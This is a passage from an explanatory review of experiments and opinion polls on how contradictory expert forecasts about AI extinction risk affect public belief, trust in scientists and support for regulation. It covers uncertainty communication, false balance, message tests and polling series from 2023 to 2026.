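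Jesch's results do not refute those of Nagler and colleagues. Her experiment had seven groups of about 100 people each, so it could have missed effects that the larger study would have found. The two studies also measured different things. Someone can complain that scientists keep changing their minds, be irritated by a health advertisement, and still plan to eat vegetables. If the same is true of AI, contradictory forecasts could make people more cynical about experts without reducing support for regulation.

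An equivalent experiment on AI would give people several weeks of contradictory articles about extinction and then, a week or more later, a warning about something less disputed, such as fraud using cloned voices. Nagler and colleagues' results suggest that the articles would make some people more resistant to the later warning. That would be a problem for critics such as Ball, who dismiss extinction but want the public to take fraud seriously. A week is short, however, compared with the three years of contradictory warnings since 2023. These studies also tested carry-over only from one health subject to another, so they give less reason to think that people tired of AI warnings will stop listening to epidemiologists.

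### Disagreement and stated uncertainty

An expert who gives extinction a 10% chance is expressing uncertainty, while two experts who put the chance at 99% and zero are in conflict. Either could reasonably leave readers unsure, but experiments suggest that uncertainty and conflict affect trust differently.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. They added uncertainty to news-style texts, either in words or as a numerical range. The topics included climate change and immigration statistics, on which many people already had strong views. Those views affected whether people trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty. Numerical ranges had only a minor effect on trust.

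Some of the same researchers repeated the test on a much larger scale. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but had no effect on trust in its source. A vague verbal statement of uncertainty did worse than a range, in line with the volcano experiment by Jenkins and colleagues.

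A small average effect can hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which government agencies gave a range for an environmental health risk. Depending on the study, 25% to 49% of people took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. According to the review, experts also lose more credibility when they contradict one another than when they agree that the answer is uncertain.

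The evidence across the field is less consistent. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 48 experiments and found mixed effects that varied with the kind of uncertainty. Kreps and Kriner found that emphasising uncertainty could erode trust in some contexts, but Kreps, quoted in Lab Manager, still recommends admitting it while explaining that scientists are constantly learning more. The effect on trust probably depends on whether people hear that a model is the best available estimate or that nobody should rely on it.

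Some evidence from outside experiments supports this. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* analysed news and social media on the island of Ireland, where three governments sometimes gave different advice. Inconsistent statements by scientists caused immediate frustration, but many articles tempered that frustration by explaining that scientific knowledge is always provisional. This was a qualitative study of what people published, so it cannot show whether those articles preserved anyone's trust.

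These results suggest that a joint statement by AI experts would probably reduce trust in the field less than a televised argument. For example, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun and has become one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI, could join LeCun in saying that nobody can yet estimate the risk of extinction, instead of each calling the other wrong. But they could sign such a statement only if they believed it. LeCun thinks the risk is close to zero, and a statement that hid this would be misleading. The numerical ranges in van der Bles and Kerr's experiments were also much narrower than the gap between AI experts, and they came from statistics based on data. Readers may take a range from zero to 99% as an admission that the experts know nothing.

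### How people explain the disagreement

Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, developed a questionnaire in which respondents rated how likely each of 17 possible reasons for scientific disagreement was. The reasons fell into three groups.

- Process and competence: some of the scientists did the work badly or lack the necessary skill.
- Interests and values: money, ideology or personal goals influenced their conclusions.
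- Complexity and uncertainty: the subject is difficult, and competent, honest people can reach different answers.

All three explanations appear in the debate about AI. Prospect questions competence, Marx blames self-interest and Véliz points to uncertainty. Someone who blames incompetence or self-interest has a reason to trust at least one side less, but someone who blames complexity can trust both sides and still be unsure who is right.

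How people explain a scientific dispute depends heavily on attitudes they already hold. Dieckmann and Johnson found that political ideology and a tendency to believe in conspiracies influenced people's explanations, mainly through how credible people already thought science was. Knowledge of science and interest in the particular dispute also mattered. Distrust can therefore come before the explanation. A survey finding that people who attribute the AI debate to greed also distrust AI researchers would not show that the debate had caused the distrust.

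Complexity is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement about AI. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about extinction differ mainly over predictions and causes, not values, though the podcast guests' arguments they studied might not reveal a financial motive. An article explaining why LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree could make the complexity explanation easier for readers to accept, but Dieckmann and Johnson's results suggest it would have less effect on people who already distrusted scientists.

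### False balance when experts are divided

Journalists often quote one expert from each side. Critics call this false balance when nearly all experts agree, because it can make a settled question look open. The obvious remedy is to state how many experts hold each view. The University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* calls this "weight of evidence" reporting and names the BBC among the organisations that have adopted it.

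*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether reading conflicting expert comments distorts people's sense of the consensus even when they know how many experts take each side. All participants saw a complete count of the experts on each side of a panel, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Koehler had climate change in mind, but the University of Waterloo explained that he used economic questions and film reviews because participants were less likely to have fixed opinions about what experts thought on those topics.

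The comments distorted participants' impressions even though they could see the exact count. Participants who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from those on which they did not. They were about one-third less likely to believe that there was a consensus, according to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*. A quotation from a named expert is presumably easier to remember than a number. In a later, more encouraging study, participants who read a statement emphasising the broad expert consensus on climate change gave less weight to people who denied climate change, Northwestern University reported. Telling people plainly what most experts believe may therefore inform them better than giving them a count.

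Neither result transfers directly to AI, because there is no consensus on the chance of extinction. In the survey Field cites, machine-learning authors were split over whether the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. It would be fair to quote one researcher from each side, but misleading to say that "most experts" consider the danger large or negligible.

News stories can still create false balance on narrower questions. Most of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a story that gave both sides equal space would understate the agreement. If Koehler is right, printing the exact percentage who agreed beside two opposing quotations would only partly correct that impression.

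Even when experts are evenly divided, quoting one from each side can also make them seem further apart than they are. Viewers of a programme that invited only Yampolskiy and LeCun would not learn that many researchers, including Hinton, hold views between the two.

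## Experiments with warnings about AI

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that showed people conflicting, revised or expired forecasts about AI and then measured their trust in experts. The snow and health studies remain the best evidence on that question. Several experiments have instead given people one warning about AI, or several from the same point of view. They show how much warnings change people's beliefs, their level of worry and what they want government to do.

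### When AI will take jobs

Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether the date of a forecast matters. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises the design. One group read no forecast. The other three read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. Everyone then answered questions about technological unemployment and about three policies: a universal basic income, limits on automation, and public funding for retraining.

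Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment but did not change their support for any of the policies. The date made little difference. According to the abstract, earlier dates generally did not increase concern, though a later UC Merced article, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports that they made people slightly more worried. The article's title is misleading, because reading a forecast did raise concern.

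If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.16. Any effect of the date on policy support was therefore probably small. This is mildly reassuring for forecasters who have to revise their dates, because if people given the date 2026 and people given 2060 want much the same from government, moving a forecast from 2027 to 2029 should not matter much in itself.

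People who notice that a forecast date has changed might still think less of the forecaster. The experiment could not test this because each participant saw only one date. Participants who read 2030 did not know that others had read 2060, so they had no reason to think the experts disagreed or had changed their minds. Comparing the groups shows the effect of giving an early date instead of a late one. To measure the effect of contradiction, Menon and Zhang would have had to show some people two dates. The abstract also does not list trust in forecasters among the outcomes.

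Their design could unintentionally help researchers study expired forecasts. In 2024, a randomly chosen group read that the job losses would come in 2026. If 2026 ends without them, researchers could interview all four groups again and test whether the 2026 group now trusts AI forecasters less than the 2060 group does. The difference might be tiny, since few people remember one short text for two years.

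### Extinction and present harms

Many critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

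In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, three groups of participants each read five headlines, along with the opening lines of each article. One group's headlines were all about existential threats from AI, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

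Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If these headlines distracted people from AI's present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect on ratings of whether AI could cause the harms, how likely they were and how much they would matter. Six of the seven estimates they report were increases, though most were too small to distinguish from chance.

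The exception came in May, when people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly failed a correction for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance, which was needed because a few of so many will look true by chance. In June, with more participants, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.11 points. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a handful of alarming headlines does not make people much less concerned about bias or misinformation.

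The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but points out that it does not show what happens to research funding or regulators' attention. For example, a minister drafting a single AI bill has to choose which risks it covers, even if voters are worried about all of them.

These experiments tested distraction rather than trust. Hoes and Gilardi list 19 outcomes, including feelings towards AI, belief in conspiracies and support for AI policy, but none is trust in the scientists or journalists behind the warnings. Participants also rated what AI could do, so the main result reflects what they believed more than how worried they were.

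### One politician, three messages

The experiment that comes closest to a mixed message is in a discussion paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Some read one of three versions of a statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy.

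- The optimistic politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic one expected fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised to do both things.

A control group read no statement. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the three statements.

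| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |

The balanced statement increased support for intervention but made people less willing to sign a petition. If hearing both sides generally has this effect, contradictory forecasts could leave the public in favour of regulation but unwilling to campaign for it. But that drop came almost entirely from the optimistic petition, so the statement may just have made a few people less enthusiastic about AI. A politician who promises to handle both problems may also make a petition seem unnecessary. And willingness to sign is a weak measure of commitment, since only about 3% of the sample actually signed.

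The averages hide differences between countries. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 8.5 points in Italy, 2.8 in the United States and only 0.3 in Germany, although Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar in all three. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among those who had started out pessimistic, so people did not simply hold their views more firmly when they read something they disagreed with.

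About two months later, the researchers interviewed 2,991 of the respondents again and found no remaining differences between the groups. This suggests that one statement has no lasting effect, but the follow-up could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points. With roughly 750 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more, and the largest original effect was slightly smaller than that.

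The balanced statement came from one speaker who admitted uncertainty, unlike the contradictions the public hears about AI. In the health experiments, people seemed to mind admitted uncertainty less than experts contradicting one another. The speaker was also a politician, who made a promise along with the forecast. The survey asked about trust in government, political parties, unions and "tech tycoons", but not in scientists or forecasters.

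### Which warning people find most compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

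Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme" for engaging the public, but their survey cannot show this because it made people choose between messages. One theme had to come last, even if all six would move people to act. The survey also had no comparison group that saw no messages, so it cannot show whether the message about jobs would make anyone more likely to write to a legislator. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political matter.

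Because each theme had only three messages, one unpopular message can also substantially lower a theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it, people chose the remaining mental health messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. In their favour, the result goes against the kind of message that they say first moved them to act, which was a warning of mortal danger. They explain the ranking by suggesting that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find the danger remote from their own lives. The ranking doesn't test any of these explanations, and people who had heard too many contradictory forecasts of extinction might have produced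 the same one.

A consultancy's message test more directly addresses whether it matters who gives the warning. In the first round of Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The argument relied on all three names together, so conservatives may have distrusted the men, disliked the reasoning, or both. Respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. By the time Engagious rewrote the script for the second round, the full extent of the Hugging Face break-in was known, so the script could cite an event as well as opinions.

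### Before and after a warning

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 the same questions before and after the event. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The last 13 minutes went to the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

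The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% before the talk to 70% afterwards. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven bands and the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so 70% was not their forecast of what will actually happen.

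People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them, which is too few to mean much.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with a frightening title and was already far more worried than most AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Forty people answered only the first survey, and anyone who left unpersuaded before the second would be among them. The study had no comparison group, so Kestin and Soares cannot separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to please the speaker, who was also a co-author. They acknowledge most of these problems. Their result shows that an hour's discussion can change the views of people who are willing to listen to one, but it provides little evidence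 about everyone else.

The audience's average confidence in its own estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, even though Kestin had argued the other side. In the snow experiments, by contrast, disagreement between forecasters made students less confident. Soares could answer each objection, which may explain the difference. Newspaper readers who see one expert contradict another seldom see the reply.

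In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions about AI, including whether humans might lose control of it and whether safety testing works, before and after reading passages about it. A passage warning of AI's dangers substantially changed their views and led them to describe AI in more human terms.

The largest reported effects come from the weakest study design. In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures rely on people's own judgments of how much their views had changed, and it is easy to agree that something you have just read was persuasive. Menon and Zhang instead compared randomly assigned groups and found no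 change in policy support, though their texts were about jobs rather than catastrophe.

### Worry moves more easily than policy

| Researchers | Belief or worry | Policy support or action | Trust in the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | Concern about job losses rose | No change | None reported |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Belief that AI could cause catastrophe rose | Not part of the main analysis | Not measured |
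| Battiston and colleagues | More people mentioned job losses after the pessimistic statement | Demand for intervention rose, willingness to sign did not | Not measured |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Messages ranked, no change measured | Not measured |
| Kestin and Soares | Estimated risk rose | Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% | Not measured |

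Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies, whereas Battiston and colleagues found that a pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention in general by almost 7 points. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, the direction of the message mattered much less, and all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. A pessimistic forecast seems to persuade some people that intervention is needed without persuading them to support a particular policy.

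Support may also be hard to raise because it is already high. Engagious found support for its six policies even among people who were not worried, and most of the Harvard audience strongly agreed about the priority before Soares spoke. If that is typical, losing trust in the warnings might not reduce support for regulation much either, because the support does not depend on believing them. This inference rests on a few small or unrepresentative samples, and national polls measure the level of support better.

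Demonstrating what AI can do may influence people's views more than a forecast does. Battiston and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered trial with a planned 1,500 participants that was scheduled for the second half of June 2026. Each participant would watch one of three videos, explaining how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated idea in economics. The outcomes include support for redistribution and for regulating AI. The registry showed no results in October 2026. The trial will not show how contradictory forecasts affect trust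 in experts, because no participant sees both videos about technology and the listed outcomes do not include such trust.

### How to test contradiction directly

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Hoes and Gilardi already had one set of headlines about catastrophe and another about AI's benefits. They could have shown a further group some of each, so that it read opposed forecasts, and added a question about how much participants trusted AI experts.

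Such an experiment would need at least four groups, which would read an alarming forecast, a reassuring forecast, both, or neither. Without the first two groups, a fall in trust among people who read both could be a reaction to the alarming forecast alone. To test how revising a forecast affects trust, researchers would show participants both forecasts, one after the other, from the same forecaster. To test how an expired forecast affects trust, they would show participants a forecast that gives a date for the event, then tell them that the date had passed without it. Researchers should also ask participants separately about forecasters' competence and honesty.

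*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly varied whether a message about AI's environmental impact was positive or negative, and whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, described in ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, measure trust in AI scientists. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested how news about AI affected trust in AI itself, using a national sample of 1,491 Americans. Trust in AI is different from trust in AI scientists, since someone who came to trust AI less might trust the people warning about it more.

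The sample would not have to be unusually large. If a changed AI forecast lowered trust only as much as a changed snow forecast did in Burgeno and Joslyn's first experiment (a d of about 0.16 by the usual formula), researchers would need about 610 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. Four groups would require about 2,440 people, the number Menon and Zhang surveyed.

Anyone who runs such an experiment now will have trouble finding people who have not already heard the contradictions. Nagler and colleagues probably had the same trouble with health news. Menon and Zhang, Hoes and Gilardi, and Battiston and colleagues all collected their main data in 2024, well before the warnings of September 2026. A new experiment would measure the effect of one more contradiction, which could be much smaller than the effect of the first.

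## Opinion polls on AI danger and on those who warn of it

Nobody has yet run an experiment on contradictory AI forecasts, but Americans have been hearing such forecasts since 2023, and pollsters have surveyed their views throughout. If the contradictions have done damage, polls could show fewer people believing that AI is dangerous or fewer trusting the experts who warn about it. Detecting either decline takes at least two polls with the same wording. Several pollsters have repeated their questions about the danger, but questions about the experts are much rarer.

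### Whether belief in the danger has fallen

In October 2026, a month after the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, Reuters/Ipsos found that 62% of American voters thought AI could put humanity's future at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. Concern may have been similar as early as May 2023, the month of the extinction statement, when 61% of respondents to a poll reported in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) believed AI could threaten civilisation. Another 22% disagreed and 17% were undecided, according to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023). The 2023 question was about a threat to civilisation and the later one about a risk to humanity's future, so the close match could be partly luck.

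The polling firm YouGov has the most useful series because it asks about extinction itself. Since 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 45% |

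YouGov asked 20,810 people the first time and 1,989 for *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). Later samples were about 1,100, and two polls of that size have to differ by about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall to 36% that MarketingProfs reported is therefore probably real, and so is the recovery. YouGov (2025) recorded a rise between March and June, and YouGov (2026) found that the recovery had lasted into the spring. The one-point gap between the first and last readings is too small to show a change in opinion.

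Belief in AI danger was no lower in YouGov's polls in 2026 than in 2023, which suggests that contradictions between forecasts do not steadily reduce it. The results up to the end of 2024 would, on their own, look like good evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because concern fell by ten points as new models came out and no catastrophe followed. At about the time of the lowest reading, Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount AI predictions. Concern then rose, even as the contradictions continued to accumulate. They might still reduce belief in quiet periods, with fresh news raising it again.

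Within those totals, the share of people who said they were not concerned at all fell from 23% in November 2023 to 16% in April 2026, while the share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18%. Growing uncertainty is consistent with the snow experiments if people have heard forecasters disagree, but the increase seems to have come from the unconcerned rather than the worried. The first poll took a single day and the second was part of a long questionnaire, and this difference in format may have affected how many people chose "not sure".

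Views of AI in general have become more negative. Quinnipiac polled 1,397 adults by telephone in March 2026, and Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Gallup (2026) found that after two years of improvement, Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. These figures make it hard to argue that the public has become less worried about AI, but they are weak evidence of whether people believe extinction warnings, because people can also turn against AI over their electricity bills or their children's homework.

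A panel study measures change more cleanly because it interviews the same people more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of interviews, in February and March and again in June and July 2026, with 1,241 people taking part in both. The share of the full sample expecting AI to affect the United States badly over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could evidently detect changes in opinion.

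### Polls after the September warnings

Three national polls went into the field within two weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September.

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% saw a moderate risk. When asked about AI development, 48% wanted to pause it, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know.

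YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, and even more respondents worried about people using the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether.

In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. More respondents thought slowing development would be a good thing (55%) than a bad thing (13%). The share who said AI was having a negative impact on society was 39%, up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The margin of error was three points, so there may have been no rise.

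In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But none of these polls asked about extinction in the same words just before the resignation, so they cannot show whether the warnings changed people's beliefs. The October figure of 62% suggests that the warnings did not change them much in either direction.

For three years, people have heard that slowing AI is urgent and that slowing it would be disastrous, often because China would take the lead. In the CBS poll, most people wanted AI development to slow down, and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. They seem to have accepted parts of both messages instead of rejecting both. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more and 23% said staying ahead did.

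Republicans and Democrats differ little on the danger of AI. In the Politico poll, 17% of Donald Trump's voters and 17% of Kamala Harris's thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the pandemic experiments by Kreps and Kriner, criticism from politicians did the most damage when it came from the party that people expected to defend the science. Neither party has that role yet for AI, at least on the question of danger. The gap is wider on regulation. In Annenberg's summer interviews, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

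### How wording changes the answer

Poll results vary with the question, from 73% of people "concerned" about human survival to 33% who see a "high risk" of extinction. A single question in the Politico poll produces an equally wide range, depending on which answers are counted. In that poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 37% saw more than a moderate risk, and 17% were almost certain. The Blaze used the broadest count when it reported that more than half of Americans believed AI could wipe out humanity.

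Polls also differ when they ask how likely an AI catastrophe is, rather than how worrying. Android Central reported a poll in which 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity". Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

| Answer counted | Poll | Share |
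|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 63% |
| AI could threaten civilisation | Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 61% |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | Android Central | 53% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, spring 2026 | 45% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument (Jain), May to June 2026 | 27% |
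| Very concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, spring 2026 | 18% |

The polls in this table asked different questions, so their results can't be read as a trend. If they were, belief in extinction would seem to have halved between the Android Central poll and The Argument's, then more than doubled by September.

The poll questions measure different things. Almost anyone can agree that AI *could* threaten civilisation, including a superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38%. More than a quarter of voters call extinction *likely*, which suggests a probability well above the "more than 10%" given by Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose estimate made headlines. A person could also be very "concerned" about a danger they consider remote, because concern depends on how bad the event would be as well as how probable it is.

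Some answers are hard to reconcile. When YouGov asked about extinction caused by "a technology", without naming one, 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so that figure should be at least as high as the figure for AI alone, which was 43% in June 2025 and 45% in 2026. The difference is small enough to be chance, but naming a danger may also make it more vivid.

Poll results also depend on the conditions stated in the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards could agree with that without being worried. The labels on the answers can also affect how a result is reported. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and wrote in *U.S. Public Attitudes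 on Artificial Intelligence* that 48.6% saw AI as "very or extremely risky" for society, but their table of results labels the same two answers "mostly" and "very" risky, which sounds much milder.

### Belief, priority and regulation

People can believe in a danger without making it a political priority. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up over 90% of those who expected extinction. Respondents could name only two issues, so the video's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care".

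Fatigue with warnings might change how people vote before it changes what they believe. A voter could keep telling pollsters that AI may end humanity but stop considering it when choosing how to vote. A single poll cannot show whether that has happened.

Support for regulation, by contrast, extends well beyond people who fear extinction, as it did in Engagious' message test. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated and 45% were concerned about the end of the human race, so at least 30% wanted more regulation without sharing that concern. Far more respondents were very concerned about deepfakes (63%) or the loss of privacy (54%) than about extinction (18%).

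### Company leaders and scientists

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That puts Dario Amodei and Sam Altman at a disadvantage when they warn about their own products, but people can distrust a company and still believe its product is dangerous.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in a 2023 national survey that people who trusted AI companies less were more willing to slow AI development or ban some of it, as were people who saw more risk. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that losing trust in a company makes anyone want stricter rules.

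Americans trust independent experts more than AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independence*. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 43% trusted independent experts to make these decisions, while 15% trusted AI companies. Anthropic paid for the survey, though it had little reason to invent a result so unflattering to itself. The question was about who should make decisions, and people might trust a scientist's forecast without wanting her to decide how AI is developed.

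Only Annenberg's surveys have measured trust in AI scientists more than once. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples in February 2024 and February 2025 to rate AI scientists on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the results with ratings of other scientists.

| | AI scientists, 2024 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
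|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |

AI scientists score 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. If failed and contradictory forecasts were the main problem, the gap would probably be larger on competence, since repeated errors make a forecaster look inept before they make her look dishonest. AI scientists scored worst on whether their work has unintended consequences, which suggests that people judge them mainly as the makers of a risky technology. But "AI scientists" is a broad label that covers both Hinton and LeCun, along with thousands of engineers who have never made a public forecast.

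Trustworthiness did not fall over the year. The samples were large enough that a drop of more than about a tenth of a point would probably have shown up. By comparison, the loss of trust that Gretton and colleagues found after pandemic advice changed would be about a quarter of a point on this scale.

But the surveys cover only a small part of the period that matters. By February 2024, the public had heard a year of warnings and rebuttals, and nobody had asked the same questions about AI scientists before then. The second survey came before *AI 2027*, before Amodei's forecast about code, and long before September 2026. Trust in science was also shifting for other reasons. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that ratings of scientists in general for competence and trustworthiness fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, so a fall for AI scientists would mean little unless it was larger than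 the fall for scientists in general.

Many polls on "trust in AI" measure trust in the technology, not in the people who warn about it. Examples include Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), and YouGov's spring 2026 poll, in which 45% had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, compared with 43% in March 2025 and 50% that June.

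### Three explanations for steady belief

The simplest explanation is that contradictory forecasts do no lasting harm. People may barely notice them or may expect experts to disagree about the future. This explanation fits the flat Reuters/Ipsos figures, the recovery in YouGov's series and the stable ratings of AI scientists.

Contradictory forecasts may also have reduced trust in experts without reducing belief in the danger. Data from Eom and colleagues show that people can believe in the danger without much trust in science. They sorted respondents by how much authority they granted to science, a measure that combines trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and confidence that science does good. Among those who granted it least, 52.9% gave AI one of the two highest risk ratings for society, compared with 48.4% of those who granted it most. People who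 distrust science may fear AI because it is a product of science, because of films, or because of what they have seen a chatbot do. If contradictory forecasts made more people distrust science, the polls on danger might not show it.

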